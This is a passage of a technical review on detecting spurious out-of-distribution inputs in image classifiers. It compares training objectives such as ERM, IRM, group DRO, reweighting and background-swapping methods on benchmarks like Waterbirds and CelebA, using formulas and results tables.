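The number of classes seems to matter for output-based scores too. Zohrabi and colleagues compared two scores computed from SPROD's prototypes, the distance to the nearest prototype and a softmax over the distances. The softmax score was substantially worse on the same features, particularly on the datasets with two classes. Softmax keeps only the differences between distances, so it reduces two distances to a single number but keeps more of the information when there are 24 or 100 classes.

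Of the five datasets, Animals MetaCoCo is closest to the example of a boat on a lake, since its unknown inputs show a whole unknown object in a familiar setting. On this dataset, SPROD's AUROC is only 2.4 points higher than softmax's. The largest gains are on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, where the test images contain no bird or no car. A general-purpose network may detect a missing object more easily than an unfamiliar animal. On Spurious ImageNet, a score based on the network's gradients reached 85.2%, about the same as SPROD.

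All 12 methods do badly on CelebA. SPROD has the best AUROC, at 61.6%, but its FPR95 is 93.7%, close to the 95% that a detector accepting inputs at random would have. Zohrabi and colleagues mention that CelebA's labels are noisy. The poor results may also come from the task itself. The known classes are "blond" and "not blond", and a bald man could reasonably count as not blond. A network that groups him with dark-haired men has arguably made no mistake, so this result is weaker evidence about spurious correlation than the others.

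The distance-based scores again detected non-spurious inputs easily. When the unknown inputs were house numbers and assorted scenes, nearest neighbours and SPROD each had a mean AUROC of 100.0% and the Mahalanobis score had 99.4%, compared with 80.8% for softmax. These results, together with those of Ming and colleagues and of Zhang and Ranganath, make it well established that feature distances detect unknown objects in unfamiliar settings, even when the training data contain a strong correlation.

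The near-perfect detection of empty scenes on Waterbirds is harder to interpret because the ResNet-50 was not trained on the bird images. Its features could not learn the correlation between birds and backgrounds, which entered only through the prototypes or a classifier fitted on top. Training on the task by ERM may make features worse for detection, since the decline that Zohrabi and colleagues saw after further training on Waterbirds seemed larger for feature-based scores. Ming and colleagues trained their networks on the task and measured an AUROC of 82.7% with the Mahalanobis score at r = 0.7, compared with 90.2% for the ResNet-50 at the higher r = 0.9. The networks differ in size and the scores use different layers, so training alone cannot explain this gap.

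## Do objectives designed to ignore the environment detect better than empirical risk minimisation?

No study has yet shown that these objectives detect out-of-distribution inputs better than ERM. Ming and colleagues compared five of them with ERM and found differences smaller than the variation between training runs. The comparison was too small to rule out a useful improvement, and the objectives may not have been given the information they need to work.

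### The objectives

All five objectives divide the training images into environments, here meaning subsets collected under different conditions, and train a classifier to work in all of them. R^e is the average loss in environment e, Φ is the part of the network that computes features, w is the classifier on top of it, and κ is the weight of a penalty.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once:

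$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

This is hard to solve because every candidate Φ raises a separate optimisation problem in each environment. In practice researchers use an approximation called IRMv1, in which Φ outputs the logits directly and w is a single number that multiplies them:

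$$\min_{\Phi}\; \sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \kappa \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

The derivative is zero if making all the logits slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. Suppose the background agrees with the label in 90% of images in one environment and 70% in another, and the classes are equally common. A classifier that used only the background and minimised the pooled loss would be 80% confident. Its confidence would be too low in the first environment and too high in the second, so the derivatives are −0.14 and 0.14, and their squares sum to 0.038. With κ at 100, the penalty is 3.8, about ten times the reduction in loss from using the background. Among classifiers with no other input, only one that ignores the background has zero penalty.

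Risk extrapolation (REx) penalises the variance of the losses across environments:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) + \kappa\, \mathrm{Var}_e\!\left[R^e(w \circ \Phi)\right]$$

In the same example, the background classifier's losses are 0.36 and 0.64, so REx penalises it too.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (GDRO), which earlier sections called group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group:

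$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[\ell(\theta; (x,y))\right]$$

Here P_g is the distribution of images in group g. Training alternates between increasing the weights of high-loss groups and adjusting the network to reduce the weighted loss.

Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) add a second network D, the adversary, which learns to predict the environment from the features. The main network learns features that make this prediction fail:

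$$\min_{\Phi,\, w}\; \max_{D}\; R(w \circ \Phi) + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}\left[\log D_e(\Phi(x))\right]$$

D_e is the probability that the adversary assigns to the correct environment. Conditional DANN (CDANN) also gives the adversary the class label, so it removes only differences between environments within the same class.

| Objective | Condition it encourages | Labels needed for each training image |
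|---|---|---|
| ERM | Low average loss | Class |
| IRM | One classifier is optimal in every environment | Class and environment |
| REx | Equal loss in every environment | Class and environment |
| GDRO | Low loss in the worst group | Class and environment, which together define the group |
| DANN | Features carry no information about the environment | Class and environment |
| CDANN | Features carry no information about the environment within a class | Class and environment |

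ERM needs much less information than the other objectives. For those, someone has to decide in advance which environment feature matters and label every training image with it.

### The comparison on Waterbirds and CelebA

Ming and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with all six objectives and measured how well the energy score detected spurious OOD inputs. They used Waterbirds at r = 0.7 and the grey-hair task from CelebA at r ≈ 0.8. The table gives averages and standard deviations over four runs, in percent.

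| Objective | Waterbirds FPR95 | Waterbirds AUROC | CelebA FPR95 | CelebA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.22 ± 13.12 | 80.98 ± 4.45 | 71.28 ± 4.12 | 82.04 ± 2.64 |
| IRM | 72.41 ± 13.27 | 81.29 ± 5.24 | 70.09 ± 3.67 | 82.66 ± 3.28 |
| GDRO | 70.79 ± 11.51 | 82.94 ± 4.59 | 68.77 ± 4.56 | 83.39 ± 3.12 |
| REx | 73.83 ± 15.26 | 81.25 ± 4.99 | 72.43 ± 3.21 | 81.88 ± 3.19 |
| DANN | 72.81 ± 13.47 | 81.11 ± 6.21 | 70.01 ± 7.47 | 82.30 ± 9.89 |
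| CDANN | 72.37 ± 14.20 | 82.13 ± 3.53 | 69.87 ± 4.19 | 82.93 ± 4.55 |

GDRO has the best average on both datasets and by both measures. Its AUROC is 1.96 percentage points higher than ERM's on Waterbirds and 1.35 points higher on CelebA. With four runs each, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −6 to +10 points on Waterbirds and −4 to +6 on CelebA. GDRO could therefore be somewhat worse than ERM, no different, or a good deal better.

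The alternative does better than ERM in nine of the ten comparisons, the exception being REx on CelebA. This is weaker evidence than nine independent comparisons would be, because all the comparisons on a dataset share the same four ERM runs. If those runs did slightly worse than usual by chance, every alternative on that dataset would look slightly better.

The correlation in Waterbirds lowered ERM's AUROC by about 7.6 points, and an objective could plausibly do no better than recover that loss. GDRO recovered about a quarter of it. Recovering all of it would still leave an FPR95 of about 60%, the rate without a correlation.

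The accuracy figures suggest that the objectives hardly changed the classifiers. Between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9, accuracy on known Waterbirds images fell from 96.8% to 94.6% under GDRO, as much as it did under ERM. A classifier that had stopped using the background should have lost less accuracy. Worst-group accuracy would be a more direct check, but Ming and colleagues report only average accuracy.

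### An invariant classifier can still use the environment

Ming and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for the result, building on *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* by Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021). Their explanation extends the Gaussian model from earlier sections to several training environments. The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, but the environment features, which are now vectors, have a different mean μ_e and variance σ_e² in each environment e.

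Their Lemma 2 shows that a combination of environment features can look invariant although none of them is. Suppose there are no more environments than environment features, and the environment means are linearly independent. Then there is a direction p of length 1 and a positive number β such that

$$\frac{p^{\top}\mu_e}{\sigma_e^2} = \beta \quad \text{for every training environment } e$$

Requiring pᵀμ_e to be proportional to σ_e² gives one linear equation per environment, and these equations always have a solution when there are at least as many unknowns as independent equations. The best classifier that uses both the invariant features and the projection pᵀz_e then gives the projection a weight of 2β in every environment, so it satisfies IRM's constraint even though it relies on the setting.

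For example, photographs from two countries might have two environment features, the amount of open water and the amount of reeds. In one country waterbirds appear near open water, so the environment mean is (1, 0). In the other they appear among reeds, so the mean is (0, 1). All variances are 1 and the classes are equally common. The best weight on open water alone would be 2 in one country and 0 in the other, so IRM would reject it as unstable. But the direction (0.71, 0.71), which adds the two features, has a projected mean of 0.71 and a best weight of 1.41 in both countries. In a third country, where landbirds are the ones near open water and the mean is (−1, 0), the same weight would tend to push the classifier towards the wrong class.

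In this example, none of the other objectives would remove the shortcut either. The projection has the same distribution in both countries, overall and within each class, so the adversaries in DANN and CDANN cannot use it to tell the countries apart. The losses are equal in all environments and groups, so REx has no variance to penalise. Using the projection also lowers the loss of every group, so GDRO would favour it. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (Cheng and Li, 2026) makes the same objection to invariance in general, pointing out that background patterns or the way images were collected and processed can produce features that are stable across environments but have little to do with the class.

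Theorem 1 applies this to unknown inputs. Suppose the object's own features carry no evidence for either class. With equally common classes, the classifier's probability for the class y = 1 is then

$$P(y=1 \mid x_{\text{out}}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta\, p^{\top} z_e}}$$

This takes every value between 0 and 1 as the projection varies, so for any confidence level there is an unknown input that reaches it. In the example, 95% confidence requires log-odds of 2.94, so a projection of only 2.94/1.41 = 2.08 is enough.

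The theorem proves that such inputs exist but doesn't show how common they are. For unknown objects in the waterbirds' usual setting, projections average 0.71 with a standard deviation of 1, so about 9% of these objects would reach 95% confidence. Whether the detector accepts them depends on how confident the classifier is about real birds. If the invariant mean is 3, as in earlier sections, the threshold is at log-odds of about 8.9, and the detector would reject practically all of the unknown objects. If the invariant mean is 1, so that the birds are hard to tell apart, the threshold falls to about 0.3, and the detector would accept 86% of the unknown objects.

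Lemma 3, which comes from Rosenfeld and colleagues, is the general form of the condition given earlier for when the environment alone predicts better than the invariant features. With equally common classes, the shortcut alone has lower risk in every training environment if

$$\sigma_e\, \beta > \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{inv}} \rVert}{\sigma_{\text{inv}}} \quad \text{for every } e$$

In the example the left side is 0.71, so the birds would have to be very hard to recognise. With an invariant mean of 0.5, the shortcut alone gives an error rate of 24% in both countries, compared with 31% for the invariant feature alone.

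More environments weaken the shortcut. If the means are perpendicular and of length 1, β is one over the square root of the number of environments. With ten environments, the weight on the shortcut falls to 0.63, and reaching 95% confidence takes a projection of 4.7. Once environments outnumber environment features, the lemma no longer guarantees that a shortcut exists. But collecting data from that many environments is expensive, and Waterbirds has only two backgrounds.

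### Were the environments suitable?

Zhang and Ranganath argue for a simpler explanation, which is that Ming and colleagues defined the environments by background alone, with all the water images in one and all the land images in the other. In that case, most of these objectives do little to discourage reliance on the background.

A classifier that uses only the background shows why. With r = 0.9 and equally common classes, 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds. The classifier gives every bird on water a 90% probability of being a waterbird, which matches the true proportion in that environment, and the same holds for landbirds on land. Rescaling the logits would not lower the loss in either environment, so the IRMv1 penalty is zero. The loss is 0.325 in both, so the REx penalty is also zero.

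Less crude classifiers have the same problem. Each image shows its own background, so knowing which environment it came from adds no information about the label. The predictor with the lowest average loss across all images is therefore also the best one within each environment, and ERM's ideal solution already satisfies IRM's constraint. The environments would have to differ in how strongly the background correlates with the label to show that the background is unreliable, as in the earlier example with 90% and 70%.

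GDRO depends on the choice of groups in the same way. If the groups are the two backgrounds, the worst group loss equals the average loss, 0.325, so GDRO adds nothing to ERM. If each group is a combination of label and background, the classifier's loss is 0.105 on the two common groups and 2.303 on the two rare ones. GDRO then pushes the classifier to stop using the background.

DANN's constraint has the opposite problem of being too strict when the environment and the label are correlated. With r = 0.9, even a perfect bird classifier would violate it, because its answers would predict the background correctly 90% of the time. If the classes were also equally common, a classifier whose features carried no information about the background could be right at most 60% of the time. For Waterbirds at r = 0.7, where about three quarters of the birds are landbirds, the limit is about 88%, or 92%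 on test images with balanced backgrounds. Ming and colleagues' DANN classifiers reached 96.1%, so they retained information about the background.

CDANN's constraint does allow a perfect bird classifier. Zhang and Ranganath's objection to it is weaker. They show that it can produce a less robust predictor than their preferred method, reweighting the training data, but only for certain families of distributions.

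It is unclear how far this explanation applies to GDRO. Ming and colleagues describe the groups as pairs of label and environment, which would be suitable. However, they based most of their implementations on DomainBed, a public collection of training methods. Zhang and Ranganath point out that DomainBed's code requires every class to appear in every environment, which rules out groups with a single label. GDRO's slightly better results are consistent with the use of label-environment pairs, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

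Results on coloured digits support the view that IRM needs environments with different correlations. In the usual version of this task, the colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, and the test images reverse the correlation. A classifier that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) quotes the original IRM results of 66.9% for IRM and 17.1% for ERM. IRM is less dependable than these figures suggest, because *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a comparison in which it reached only 54.8%, with a standard deviation of 8.3 points. These are all classification results, and nobody seems to have run the matching detection experiment on Waterbirds.

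Zhang and Ranganath's is the better of the two explanations for IRM's failure in this experiment. The shortcut in Lemma 2 is a general limitation that could remain even with corrected environments, but IRM can fail without such a subtle shortcut when the background defines the environments.

### How ERM became a strong baseline

Ming and colleagues also say their result fits a wider pattern. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who created DomainBed, tested methods for OOD generalisation. In this kind of test, a model trains on several domains, such as photographs and paintings of the same objects, and then classifies images from a domain it has never seen. According to Ming and colleagues' summary, no method beat ERM across a broad range of datasets. Many of the methods had looked better than ERM in the papers that introduced them, so this finding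 changed what researchers accept as evidence of an improvement.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) still states that no current algorithm has shown a significant improvement over ERM in experiments. It cites earlier benchmarks, including DomainBed, for this claim and does not retest it.

ERM has much lower worst-group accuracy than objectives designed to ignore the environment when the researcher knows which environment feature is misleading. The table gives worst-group accuracy from two recent papers, each of which proposes its own method. In CivilComments, the model classifies online comments as toxic or not, and the environment feature is whether a comment mentions a particular demographic group.

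| Comparison | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 55.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | GDRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 70.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | ProME | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Park and colleagues | ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Park and colleagues | GDRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 70.6% |
| Park and colleagues | SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 74.0% |

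SCER, Park and colleagues' method, adds two terms to a worst-group loss. It averages each group's feature vectors and computes two directions, one that separates backgrounds within a class and one that separates classes within a background. It then penalises classifier weights for aligning with the first direction and rewards them for aligning with the second. On coloured digits with a 99% correlation, SCER's worst-group accuracy was 56.0%, compared with 38.7% for GDRO and 8.5% for ERM.

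ProME does not need environment labels for the training images. It trains briefly with ERM, then splits the images in half by margin, which is how much closer an image is to the average of its own class than to the average of the other class. On Waterbirds, the half with smaller margins contained most of the birds on unusual backgrounds, so the two halves differ in how well the background predicts the label. IRM and REx require this difference, and ProME applies both penalties to the two halves.

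In Wang and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, the penalties raised worst-group accuracy from 73.0% to 78.9%, averaged over three runs. But the advantage disappeared once they refitted the last layer on balanced groups, which gave 90.3% with the penalties and 90.7% without. As with GDRO in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, the penalties seem to have improved how the network weighted its features more than the features themselves.

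This makes the detection result somewhat more surprising. The energy score depends on the last layer's weights, so an objective that corrected those weights should have had a good chance of improving the score. Ming and colleagues therefore did not miss an effect by choosing an unsuitable score.

The domain-generalisation and worst-group results do not conflict, because the two tasks provide different information. When the test domain is new, the method has no information about which features will stop predicting the class. In worst-group benchmarks, the training or validation labels identify the misleading feature, which also appears in the test data. Rejecting a boat on a lake resembles the worst-group task in that the background is familiar, but the classifier has no labelled examples of boats. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues measured detection, so their results do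 not show that the same methods would reject the boat.

### What a fair comparison needs

The published accuracies depend heavily on the experimental set-up. GDRO scores 91.4% on Waterbirds in one of the two papers and 78.6% in the other. This 12.8-point gap is much larger than most differences between competing methods, and neither figure varied by much more than a point between runs. Wang and colleagues took their baseline figures from the original publications and describe the table as a comparison of reported results rather than a controlled comparison.

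Tuning is one source of such gaps. Park and colleagues followed the DomainBed procedure and ran a random search over every method's settings. For IRM, they searched penalty weights from 0.1 to 100,000, a wide range because the right value is hard to know in advance. ERM has no penalty weight to tune. Ming and colleagues describe a search over learning rates and weight decay, but not over the weight of the IRM penalty or of the adversary. If they left those weights at their defaults, the comparison may have disadvantaged the alternatives to ERM.

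The data used to choose the settings also matter. Ming and colleagues used held-out images with the same correlation as the training data. Selecting for average accuracy on such images favours classifiers that use the background, which works against any objective designed to prevent this. Selecting for worst-group accuracy avoids the problem but requires environment labels on the held-out images.

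Those labels can help ERM too. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, distinguish methods that need group labels for the training data, methods that need them for a smaller held-out set, and methods that use them only to choose a model. Comparing methods across these categories measures the effect of the labels as well as the objective. In Wang and colleagues' table, ERM uses no group labels and scores 46.9% on CelebA. Park and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to choose the settings for every method, including ERM, and ERM scored 62.6%. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because the papers differ in other ways and ERM did worse on Waterbirds in Park and colleagues' comparison. But part of a method's lead over an ERM baseline that uses no group labels may come from model selection.

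Researchers should also not tune a detection method on the unknown inputs used to test it. Worst-group accuracy on known images is a reasonable measure to tune on instead, and reporting it with FPR95 and AUROC would help separate two kinds of failure. If GDRO raised worst-group accuracy but not AUROC, that would be evidence that reliance on the background was not the main obstacle to detection, whereas if it raised neither, the objective had not worked.

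Finally, a fair comparison needs many more runs. AUROC on Waterbirds varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. An experimenter would therefore need about 80 runs of each objective to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points at the 5% significance level, and about 13 runs of each to detect a difference of 5 points. Training all the objectives on the same generated datasets and comparing them dataset by dataset should reduce the number of runs needed, because some versions of Waterbirds are harder than others for every objective.

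## Does breaking the correlation in the training data improve detection?

Breaking the link between environment and label during training generally improves output-based detection of spurious OOD inputs, although the best-controlled gain is modest. The simplest method reweights the training images without altering them. Other methods paste objects onto new backgrounds, or train the classifier to have low confidence on images in which the object has been destroyed. Reported gains for some of these other methods are much larger, but it is less clear that breaking the correlation explains them.

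### Reweighting

Zhang and Ranganath start from the probability of drawing an image x with label y and environment z from the training data:

$$p(x,y,z) = p(x \mid y,z)\; p(y \mid z)\; p(z)$$

The middle factor contains the correlation, because it is the probability of the label given the environment. If the environment carried no information about the label, this factor would be p(y). Substituting p(y) gives a new distribution, marked ⊥ for independence:

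$$p_{\perp}(x,y,z) = p(x \mid y,z)\; p(y)\; p(z) = p(x,y,z)\,\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

Averaging over the new distribution is therefore the same as averaging over the original data with each image weighted by p(y)/p(y|z). Suppose the classes are equally common and r = 0.9. Then 90% of the birds on water are waterbirds, so a waterbird on water gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a landbird on water gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of every 100 birds on water, the weights of the 90 waterbirds add up to 50, as do those of the 10 landbirds, so the background no longer predicts the label.

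When the environment labels are known, the weights come from counting the images in each group. On Waterbirds, Zhang and Ranganath also balanced the two classes, since about three quarters of the birds are landbirds. At r = 0.9, each of the 111 waterbirds on land would then count about 15 times. Giving a few images such large weights makes the average noisier. With weights of 0.56 and 5, the weighted average is roughly as noisy as a plain average over 36% as many images.

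In the Gaussian example, the best classifier under the new distribution gives the background no weight. For the general case, Zhang and Ranganath rely on a theorem that Puli and colleagues proved in 2022. The theorem covers all distributions that differ from the training data only in how the environment relates to the label. If the image itself shows the environment, as most photographs do, and these distributions are varied enough, the best predictor under p⊥ has the best worst-case performance across them. The theorem applies to classifying known objects, so whether the benefit extends to rejecting unknown ones has to be tested experimentally.

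Reweighting also adds no new images, so a large network can still memorise the 111 waterbirds on land. Zhang and Ranganath trained their network on Waterbirds for 30 epochs and kept the version with the lowest reweighted validation loss, which should limit the damage from memorising.

### A gain of about two standard errors

On Waterbirds at r = 0.7, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC for spurious OOD inputs from 82.14% to 86.86%. These are averages over four seeds, with standard errors of 1.55 and 1.59 points. Zhang and Ranganath call the 4.7-point difference statistically significant. It is 2.1 times its standard error, but an ordinary t-test with four runs on each side gives a p-value of about 0.08.

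Other results make the improvement more believable. Reweighting also helped on CelebA and the coloured digits, and with several output-based scores, except for the energy score on the digits. When Zhang and Ranganath repeated the experiment on three more generated versions of Waterbirds, the absolute numbers changed a lot, but reweighting still improved output-based detection.

A gain of 4.7 points is also plausible, since it is more than half of the 7.6 points that Ming and colleagues' ERM classifiers lost because of the correlation. The comparison is loose because the two figures come from different papers.

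Some of the gain may come from how the networks were selected. The reweighted runs used a reweighted validation loss to choose among the saved versions of the network, while the ERM runs used the ordinary one, which favours versions that use the background. Choosing the ERM networks by the reweighted loss as well would show how much of the gain comes from the training.

Reweighting still minimises an average loss. If the environment and label are already independent, every weight equals 1 and the method is identical to ERM. So I don't think averaging itself can be what harms detection here. Reweighting changes the distribution over which the loss is averaged, so the training data are part of the cause. They are not the whole cause, because gradient descent can rely on the background more than the data justify, and ERM classifiers wrongly accept many empty scenes even when the groups are balanced.

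Zhang and Ranganath suggest that detection improves because the classifier becomes more robust. Their accuracy figures on balanced test sets only partly support this. At r = 0.9, reweighting raised accuracy from 48.9% to 75.9% on the digits and from 84.7% to 89.0% on CelebA. But on Waterbirds at r = 0.7, AUROC rose by 4.7 points while accuracy went from 93.1% to 92.9%. A classifier can evidently get better at rejecting unknown inputs without getting better at classifying known ones. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) similarly found that classification accuracy did not reliably predict detection performance across 56 ResNet-50 networks trained in different ways.

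### Removing the environment from the features

Reweighting does little to the features themselves. On Waterbirds at r = 0.9, a separate model could predict the background from them almost as well as after ERM. This agrees with the earlier finding that robust objectives mostly change how the last layer uses the features. A feature-based score has little reason to improve, so Zhang and Ranganath add a penalty for it:

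$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\perp} + \lambda\, I_{\perp}(z;\, h(x), y), \qquad I_{\perp} = \mathbb{E}_{\perp}\!\left[\log \frac{p_{\perp}(z \mid h(x), y)}{p_{\perp}(z)}\right]$$

The first term is the reweighted classification loss. The second is a penalty equal to the mutual information between the environment and the pair of features and label. To estimate it, a second network, the critic, predicts the environment from the features and label. The penalty measures how much better these predictions are than predictions based only on how common each environment is. It is zero when the features carry no information about the environment, either overall or within a class.

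It would not be enough for the stored feature to be independent of the environment overall. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which known inputs have a class property y and an environment z, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network stores a single number, y + z, and subtracts 1 if the sum exceeds 1. For known inputs, this number is evenly spread whatever the environment, so it gives no information about z. But if unknown inputs have y between −1 and 0, half of them get a number between 0 and 1, the same range as the known inputs. If the network stored y alone, known and unknown inputs would never overlap. The penalty rules out this feature because knowing y makes it possible to work out z from the stored number.

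The penalty also has to use the reweighted distribution. In the original data at r = 0.9, a feature that recorded only the kind of bird would predict the background 90% of the time, giving it 0.53 bits of information about the background. Penalising that information would push the network to discard information about the bird. At r = 1, features independent of the background could contain no information about the label. After reweighting, the same bird feature carries no information about the background, so it incurs no penalty.

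The table shows results on Waterbirds at r = 0.9. The two detection columns use house numbers, which are non-spurious OOD inputs.

| Training | Accuracy, balanced test set | Softmax AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC | AUROC for predicting the background from the features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.4% | 91.5% | 99.0% | 93.5% |
| Reweighting | 90.9% | 96.3% | 98.5% | 92.7% |
| Reweighting and penalty | 90.0% | 69.8% | 100.0% | 74.5% |

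For spurious OOD inputs, reweighting with the penalty gave a statistically significant improvement in the Mahalanobis score on Waterbirds at both correlations and on CelebA at r = 0.7. On CelebA at r = 0.9, the results varied too much between runs to tell whether it helped. Penalising only the overall dependence did worse than the joint penalty on Waterbirds at r = 0.9, as the example suggests.

On the coloured digits, the penalty did not help. The digit only partly predicts the label, so each class contains both zeros and ones. If the features record the digit alone, each class forms two clusters, and the class average used by the Mahalanobis score falls in the empty space between them. Even for blue digits, which are easy to detect after ERM, the penalty reduced the Mahalanobis score's AUROC at r = 0.7 from 99.5% to 65.0%. This exception comes from an unusual dataset and probably matters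 little for tasks where some feature of the object determines its class.

As the table shows, the penalty lowered the softmax score's AUROC for house numbers from 96.3% to 69.8%, which Zhang and Ranganath attribute to the difficulty of the optimisation. The designer therefore has to choose a score before training the network. Training is also slow, because the critic needs two epochs of its own between every two steps of the main network. Detection afterwards takes no longer than with ERM.

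### Knowing the environment in advance

The main drawback of breaking the correlation is that someone has to know which environment feature is misleading. Zhang and Ranganath partly avoid this with a variant that needs no environment labels. It treats the outer border of each image as the environment and estimates p(y|z) by training a network to predict the label from the border alone. On Waterbirds, the variant's detection and accuracy were comparable to those achieved with the exact labels.

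The variant depends on the birds being near the centre. If a wing reached into the border, the weights would break the correlation between wings and labels too. The border network's probabilities must also be well calibrated. If it memorised its training images, it would give every correct label a probability near 1, all the weights in a balanced dataset would be about 0.5, and training would reduce to ERM.

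Real data may contain several misleading features at once. Zohrabi and colleagues introduced this setting to OOD detection with UrbanCars. Suppose two such features each matched the label 90% of the time, independently of each other. Images in which neither matched would make up only 1% of their class, and each would need a weight of 41. Reweighting cannot fix a perfect correlation, because there are no mismatched images to weight.

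For classification, many of the exceptions can be found automatically. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* used the training images it flagged as fragile to rebalance Waterbirds, which raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true group labels. The procedure takes two passes through the trained network per image, so trying it for detection would take little compute.

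### Changing the backgrounds

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds breaks the correlation without relying on a handful of rare images. *BackMix* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with outlined objects. It treated 12 classes as known and 6 as unknown, and used the softmax score to detect the unknown ones. The table compares three kinds of training image. Accuracy is measured on ordinary photographs of the known classes.

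| Training images | Accuracy | AUROC, unknown COCO classes | AUROC, same but known objects on swapped backgrounds | AUROC, iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 80.1% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 74.9% |
| Objects on plain grey | 17.9% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Objects on other images' backgrounds | 76.4% | 69.5% | 83.6% | 85.6% |

The second column of results is closest to the boat on the lake example, since the unknown objects come from the same collection of scenes. In that column, swapping backgrounds raised AUROC by only 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Some loss of accuracy is unsurprising, because everyday scenes do help to identify objects.

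The 24.6-point gain in the next column may partly come from the network recognising edited images, since it was trained on composites and the known test images are composites, while the unknown ones are untouched photographs. The gain on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, doesn't have this problem because the known and unknown test images are both untouched. But the iNaturalist images have little in common with the known classes, and COCO has no controlled correlation, so this gain isn't strong evidence about spurious inputs.

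Replacing the whole background with grey failed badly, because the network never learned to ignore real backgrounds. The full BackMix method estimates where the object is from the classifier's activations, so it does not need object outlines. It then replaces random patches of the image with background from another image.

Newer methods produce more convincing images. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses an image generator to repaint the background of every Waterbirds training image four times, as an ocean, a misty lake, a mountain and a forest. Two of these backgrounds are water and two are land, so r is 0.5 among the new images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) learns to separate birds from backgrounds across the whole dataset using only 287 hand-labelled masks.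 Both aim to improve classification, and testing the resulting networks on empty lakes would be an obvious next step.

### Synthetic outliers that keep the background

With reweighting and swapping, the classifier still trains only on pictures of known objects, so neither method directly constrains what it does with a picture of a lake with no bird. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) adds this constraint by making such pictures from the training data. The method, ASCOOD, takes the same approach as Regmi's experiment described earlier and has three steps.

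1. Compute how strongly each pixel affects the logit of the correct class, and keep only the pixels with the largest effect. These should lie mostly on the bird.
2. Add a large multiple of these gradients to the image. This destroys the bird while leaving most of the background alone.
3. Train the network to classify the original images correctly and to give equal probabilities to all classes for the altered ones.

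The network also standardises each feature vector, which fixes the vector's length.

The Gaussian example shows why the third step should work. An altered image has an invariant feature near 0 and an ordinary background. To give the two classes equal probabilities, a classifier must output log-odds of 0 for these images whatever the background. When the classes are equally common, a linear classifier can do this only if it gives the background no weight.

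The table compares ASCOOD with the softmax score on a classifier trained by ERM. The first two rows cover spurious OOD inputs, and the rest cover conventional benchmarks.

| Known classes | OOD inputs | ERM, FPR95 | ASCOOD, FPR95 | ERM, AUROC | ASCOOD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious | 60.4% | 11.4% | 77.2% | 97.5% |
| CelebA | Spurious | 56.0% | 42.6% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Waterbirds | Conventional | 50.9% | 10.0% | 79.8% | 98.0% |
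| CIFAR-10 | Conventional | 29.9% | 7.7% | 91.1% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Conventional | 57.5% | 29.9% | 78.5% | 91.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Conventional | 41.2% | 23.1% | 88.8% | 94.0% |

Accuracy on known images barely changed. Detection of spurious Waterbirds inputs improved far more than it did with reweighting, and by much too large a margin to be chance. The best of the 29 competing methods had an FPR95 of 31.7% on these inputs.

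It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from breaking the reliance on backgrounds. The method also improved detection considerably on CIFAR and ImageNet-100, where no correlation had been deliberately introduced. Standardising the features also helped. In a test on photographs of aircraft, where the unknown inputs closely resembled the known ones, FPR95 was 63.8% with the softmax baseline, 55.2% with the altered images alone and 47.9% with standardised features added. If Waterbirds is similar, the altered images account for only part of the gain there.

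A comparison with ordinary outlier training offers some support for keeping the background. Regmi trained classifiers to be uncertain about photographs of cars, which by design share no background with the training data. On spurious inputs, the better of two such methods had an FPR95 of 33.3% on Waterbirds and 77.5% on CelebA, while ASCOOD had 12.2% and 42.6%. However, an empty lake closely resembles an altered image of a bird on a lake, so the Waterbirds test suits ASCOOD unusually well, and a boat would be a harder test.

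### Background patches

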